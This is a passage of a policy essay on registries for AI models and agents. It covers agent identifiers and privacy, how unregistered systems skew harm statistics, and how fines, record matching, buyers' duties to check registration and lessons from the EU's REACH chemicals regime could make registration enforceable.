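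*Web3 x AI Agents* suggests making entries costly, for instance by requiring a deposit, which resembles Werbach's bond. But a $100 deposit on each of 10,000 short-lived agents would tie up $1 million, and a company could avoid most of that by listing them all as one agent, or all of it by not registering them. A deposit for each deployer, scaled to what its agents are allowed to spend, would probably work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also lists unsolved problems with agent identifiers, including implementation, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering, and says it is too early to judge whether they will work at scale.

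Privacy is a more basic objection. If an agent buys medicine for a patient and every shop can look up the agent's owner, the registry reveals the patient's illness. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) criticises the industry's assumption that accountability requires agents to reveal who is behind them. It proposes a system for China in which businesses would not learn who is behind an agent, and only a lawful authority following due process could find out.

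This would protect the patient from shops, though not from a government that ignored due process. It would also sacrifice much of the benefit Hadfield wants from a public record, since the wholesaler would have to go through an authority to learn whom to sue. One compromise would be to publish the names of companies that deploy agents commercially and keep private individuals' names sealed.

### How missing entries distort harm rates

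Suppose pharmacies use 1,000 ordering agents, of which 600 are registered, and each serious error in a year involves a different agent.

| | Agents | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Unregistered | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% |

An official who counts only errors that match a registry entry will calculate an error rate of 1 per cent, when the true rate is 2.6 per cent. Lawmakers who rely on the lower figure might decide that ordering agents are safe enough to exempt from testing. If the official instead divides all 26 errors by the 600 registered agents, the result is 4.3 per cent, which is too high.

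The figures can also make successful enforcement look like failure. If 300 of the unregistered agents join the following year and behave as before, they add about 15 errors. The registry then records 21 errors among 900 agents, or 2.3 per cent. The reported rate more than doubles, even though no agent has become more dangerous.

The registry's rate is too low only if unregistered systems are riskier than registered ones. They may be, since internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and the gaps in New York's hiring audits and Germany's public registers suggest that organisations are slower to list systems that might embarrass them. But harmless hobby projects also go unregistered, and if they outnumber the dangerous systems, the rate will be too high. Nobody can tell from the registry alone whether its rate is too low or too high.

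*Law at the Speed of AI* argues for compulsory registration from the start because the benefits grow with the share of agents registered. But even when that share is high, an error rate calculated from the registry can still be inaccurate. If 950 of 1,000 agents were registered and caused ten errors, while the other 50 caused ten more, the registry would miss half the errors despite covering 95 per cent of the agents.

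Officials could test for the problem by collecting a year's errors from wholesalers and hospitals and checking whether each agent involved had a registration number. In the first example, 20 of the 26 cases would involve an agent without one. Officials would then know not to rely on the 1 per cent figure, even if they didn't know how many unregistered agents exist.

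## What gives a regulator power over those who do not register?

A developer that leaves a model out of a registry saves the cost of registering it and risks a penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that officials detect the violation, multiplied by the chance that they then act on it, multiplied by the fine. A high maximum fine achieves little if either chance is close to zero.

### A fine against a month's delay

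Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly turnover has a new model that will earn $20 million a month in profit. The registry entry must include the result of a safety test that will take another month. The developer can wait and lose $20 million if rivals take that month's sales, or it can launch now without registering.

California, New York and Illinois cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For a developer with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million.

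| Chance of detection | Chance of action once detected | Expected penalty, $1 million fine | Expected penalty, 3 per cent of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $50,000 | $3 million |
| 80% | 50% | $400,000 | $24 million |
| 100% | 100% | $1 million | $60 million |

The $1 million fine can't deter this developer even if punishment is certain, because waiting costs 20 times as much. The percentage fine deters it only if the chance that the regulator both detects the violation and acts on it is above one in three. The FDA was far below that level, having fined nobody for overdue trial results by May 2026.

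But registration would usually cost much less than a month's delay. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for information that developers already have. If the form takes $30,000 of staff time, even the expected penalty of $50,000 in the first row is enough to make registering cheaper. A registry that requires new tests therefore needs much stronger enforcement than one that collects a name and a compute total.

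McKernon and colleagues recommend fining developers either a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum for each day of non-compliance. A single fixed fine is hard to set because some models come from small academic teams and others from very rich companies. They cite as precedents fines of $2.3 billion for Pfizer (4.6 per cent of its turnover), €1.2 billion for Meta and $4.3 billion for Volkswagen. But Pfizer had promoted drugs for unapproved uses, Meta had broken data-transfer rules, and Volkswagen had cheated in emissions tests. A court might be far less willing to fine a company such a share of its turnover for failing to submit a form.

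### Finding what nobody registered

Officials can raise the chance of detection by comparing the registry with records that somebody else keeps.

| Record | What it could reveal | Use for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A system that did harm and has no entry | The EU and California collect reports, but neither has a working registry to match them with |
| Government purchase records | AI that an agency bought and left out of its inventory | No government appears to check these routinely |
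| App listings | A public app without a filing number | China, through its app stores |
| Reports by staff | A model that only insiders know about | The EU has a reporting tool; California protects some employees |
| Cloud companies' records | A training run above a compute threshold | No government appears to use these to check a registry |

Cloud records could reveal a model during training, months before anyone sells it, but they would miss a developer that trains in its own data centres. App listings reveal only what a company offers to the public. Incident reports are filed only after harm has occurred, and only if someone recognises that an AI system was involved.

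The EU relies mostly on people who come forward. The European Commission has opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. This last channel could be valuable because a company like the fictional Harbour Software knows whether its supplier has sent the technical documents the law requires. But Harbour may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

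Better evidence on record matching comes from the chemicals trade. Inspectors who enforce REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, can compare its register with customs declarations. The European Chemicals Agency's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) describes a campaign in which 29 European countries checked imports during 2024. In 963 of the 1,211 registration checks, inspectors worked from import records requested from customs. They found violations in 14 per cent of those checks, and these made up roughly nine-tenths of all the missing or faulty registrations in the campaign. In another 87 checks, customs stopped shipments that inspectors had selected through risk analysis, and none of those broke the registration rules.

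A model can enter a country as a download, without a customs declaration. App stores and cloud companies probably hold the closest thing to import records, so a government that wanted to match records on this scale would first have to require those companies to share theirs.

### Making buyers check

A government can make unregistered models hard to sell instead of looking for every one. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a ban on using unregistered models. The ban would apply to companies, individuals and government bodies, which could ask the developer for evidence of registration.

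McKernon and colleagues worked out how a buyer would comply. The registry would give each model a public identifier and its developer a digital certificate. Before building its pharmacy chatbot, Dose, on a model, Harbour would look up the identifier on a public website, or its software could check the certificate automatically, as a web browser does before it shows a padlock beside an address. If Harbour skipped the check and the model turned out to be unregistered, it could be fined based on how much it used the model and, if it were a large company, on its turnover. The duty to check might start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

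McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to affect mainly businesses, such as phone makers and search engines, that build AI into products or resell access to it. They don't want to prosecute ordinary people for using a chatbot. Suppose these businesses account for half of the $20 million a month in the earlier example. If they refuse an unregistered model, the developer loses $10 million a month until it registers, and no official has to prove a case in court. Medical journals put similar pressure on drug trial sponsors, as Chinese app stores do on developers without a filing.

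The proposal cites three precedents. Banks must verify their customers' identities. Pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. Employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the United States.

Pharmacies are the closest match, since the pharmacist checks the prescriber against an official list. But everyone who prescribes controlled drugs must be registered, so a missing entry always signals a problem. Most AI models would fall below the threshold and need no entry. If Harbour finds no entry for a model, it can't tell whether the developer broke the law or used too little training compute to be covered. McKernon and colleagues limit the buyers' duty to models that meet the criteria for registration, but Harbour can't measure a supplier's training compute.

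Under one proposal, developers would guarantee by contract to large clients that a model is registered or demonstrably exempt, and a client could sue if the guarantee proved false. A small company that accepts a supplier's standard terms online lacks the bargaining power to demand such a guarantee. The registry would help more if it also listed models whose developers had declared them exempt, as the EU's database will do for exempt uses of AI. Harbour could then treat a model's absence from both lists as a warning.

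### "No data, no market"

A law can give a regulator power over those who do not register by closing the market to them. Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, *No data, no market* (2006), bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU unless they have completed any registration the regulation requires.

In the 2024 campaign, inspectors checked 803 substances that needed a registration. Of these, 146 (18 per cent) broke the rules, nearly always because the registration was missing. The rate was 7 per cent for substances imported on their own and 32 per cent for substances in mixtures. Importers of mixtures often didn't know what they were selling, according to ECHA's announcement, reproduced by the trade site Textination in *One out of three of substances in mixtures* (2025). Inspectors chose goods they suspected, so these rates don't describe imports as a whole.

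A pharmacy that buys Dose is in much the same position as the importer of a mixture, because it knows the product's name but may not know which model it contains. A buyers' duty therefore needs a second rule that makes sellers disclose the model, so that the pharmacy can look it up.

When inspectors caught a violation before customs released the goods, the authorities almost always refused entry or required a correction first. But most registration checks came later, when the goods were already in the country. An earlier ECHA project, which covered European manufacturers as well as importers, found that 77 of 1,193 substances (6.5 per cent) had no registration. Authorities mostly responded with written advice and orders, though they fined some companies and a few faced prosecution.

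These results suggest that the ban on sale gets most substances into the register, at least among companies that know what they are selling. Companies comply much less well with the rules on what their files must contain. *REACH Compliance* (2017), by Springer, Müller and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), examined 1,814 registration files for chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. Later in the same project, the BfR reported that, averaged across the safety questions it had assessed, 31 per cent of the files for these high-volume chemicals met the requirements, 32 per cent failed, and the rest were still undecided.

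Registrants had departed from the standard tests about 70 per cent of the time. REACH allows this if they can justify it, for instance with data on a similar chemical, but the justifications were often inadequate. The BfR institute's slides, *NO DATA, NO MARKET?*, quote an EU review that found non-compliance had stayed "well over 50%" for nine years and only a quarter of registrants routinely reviewed their data.

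A chemical company can't sell without a registration, so it has a strong incentive to get one. It has less incentive to supply good data, because a registered company rarely loses market access over poor data. ECHA has no legal power to revoke that access after a failed check, according to an agency statement carried by the news service Chemycal, and has to leave enforcement to national authorities. In 2025 the agency sent 208 requests for missing data after 214 checks. It judged 70 per cent of the 241 replies it received that year to be sufficient and asked national authorities to pursue the others, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026).

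An AI registry could avoid this weakness if, as Hadfield and colleagues suggested, officials could suspend false or incomplete entries, because business customers would then have to stop using the model. But suspension would be a drastic response to a wrong token count, and hundreds of companies like Harbour might have to take their products offline. Officials would probably hesitate to suspend an entry unless they also had a milder power, such as publishing a notice on the entry with a deadline for correcting it.

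### Three objections to the buyers' duty

A village pharmacy might use four AI products, each built on several models that change during the year. Looking up one number takes a minute, but finding out which numbers to look up could take days. REACH spares small buyers by letting a foreign manufacturer appoint an "only representative" in the EU to register a substance on behalf of all its importers, and 357 of the 803 substances in the 2024 campaign complied in this way. A law on AI could similarly make Harbour responsible for checking the models inside Dose and let the pharmacies rely on Harbour's written declaration, so that they would have only one document to keep for each product.

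Another objection is that buyers would check only that an entry exists, and developers would put as little effort into the contents as chemical companies did. This objection is more serious, because Harbour cannot judge a confidential entry and has no reason to try. The logo that McKernon and colleagues want registered developers to display could make the problem worse. They warn, when discussing safety tests, of "safety-washing", in which weak testing persuades the public that a model is safe. A pharmacist who sees an official logo on Dose may well assume that someone has tested its advice on doses, when an official has only received a form. Even though buyers can enforce the duty to register, officials still have to make sure that entries are truthful.

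The duty could also strengthen the largest suppliers. A cautious purchasing department may refuse any model without a registration number, even if the law exempts it, because refusing is easier than confirming the exemption. A start-up whose model falls below the threshold could then lose customers to a large laboratory. Volunteers who maintain a free model would be even worse off because they may have no company that can sign a guarantee. Cheap voluntary registration would help the start-up, and a public list of exempt models would help both. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, because no government appears to have placed such a duty on buyers of AI models in general.

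### Public entries and secret ones

If anyone can download a list of registered models, with the date of each entry and the reports due from its developer, a researcher can count missing reports and compare developers. The drug trial tracker at Oxford depends on such data. In a small example for AI, the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so outsiders can see when a known developer hasn't done so. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

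McKernon and colleagues would let the public find out only whether a particular developer has registered a particular model. Buyers need that answer, and anyone who suspects that a model is missing can look it up. But researchers would need to see the full list to count how many models are registered or how many entries are out of date.

Some of their reasons for secrecy are strong. Thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model, and competitors could use details of its architecture and training methods. Criminals could use the results of some capability tests to learn what a model can do and how to get around its safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps most of its records on nuclear material confidential for similar reasons.

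They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up, face less public scrutiny and meet less resistance from AI companies. These are political advantages, but less scrutiny is also a drawback, because public scrutiny exposes violations that officials miss.

A split registry could publish what outsiders need for counting and withhold what could do harm.

| Subject | Open to everyone | Officials only |
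|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name, identifier, dates of entry and changes | Emergency contacts and people with access to the model |
| Size | Which threshold the model crossed | Exact compute, parameters and architecture |
| Tests | Which tests the developer planned and whether it submitted the results | Results that would help someone misuse the model |
| Security | Whether the developer has filed a description of its measures | The measures themselves and the location of hardware |
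| Later reports | Due dates and dates of receipt | Passages that contain trade secrets or security details |

With this split, a campaign group could see that a report was overdue without having access to the reports themselves. A developer could object that the name and date of an unreleased model would alert its rivals. The registry could withhold those entries until launch and, until then, publish only the number of unreleased models each developer had registered. Only officials could spot false statements in the confidential column, so the arrangement works only if the registry has enough staff to read it.

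### Enough people to read the entries

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers over frontier models of any authority outside China. Christoph describes three stages. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require changes or, in an extreme case, order the developer to withdraw the model from the market.

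A company that ignores a request for information can receive a second request and then a fine, according to Euractiv. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for withholding documents or refusing access is the same as for breaking the main rules.

The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

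The Office has moved quickly so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Euractiv reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is not yet clear whether the Office will impose a fine.

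If each of the 34 compliance staff could review one company's documents a month, the team could complete about 400 reviews a year. That would be enough to review each of the few dozen companies that develop general-purpose models several times, but not nearly enough to cover a database with thousands of recruitment tools and credit-scoring systems. Checking technical files thoroughly can also take much longer than a month. Britain's chemicals regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, completed 13 checks of registration files in 2025 and had 19 more under way at the end of the year, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*. Six of the 13 led to draft decisions asking for missing data.

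Governments could hire private firms to do some of the checking, just as Illinois will require developers to hire private auditors. McKernon and colleagues advise against outsourcing much of a registry. They say outsourced supervision failed with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with the aircraft safety checks that US regulators had delegated to Boeing. They also think that officials who read the entries themselves will learn enough to write better rules. This is a good reason to keep the registry in-house, although a government that can't match AI companies' salaries may still have to pay for some outside expertise.

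National market surveillance authorities will be responsible for most high-risk systems in the EU (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, Yicai reports, citing a briefing by the same service.
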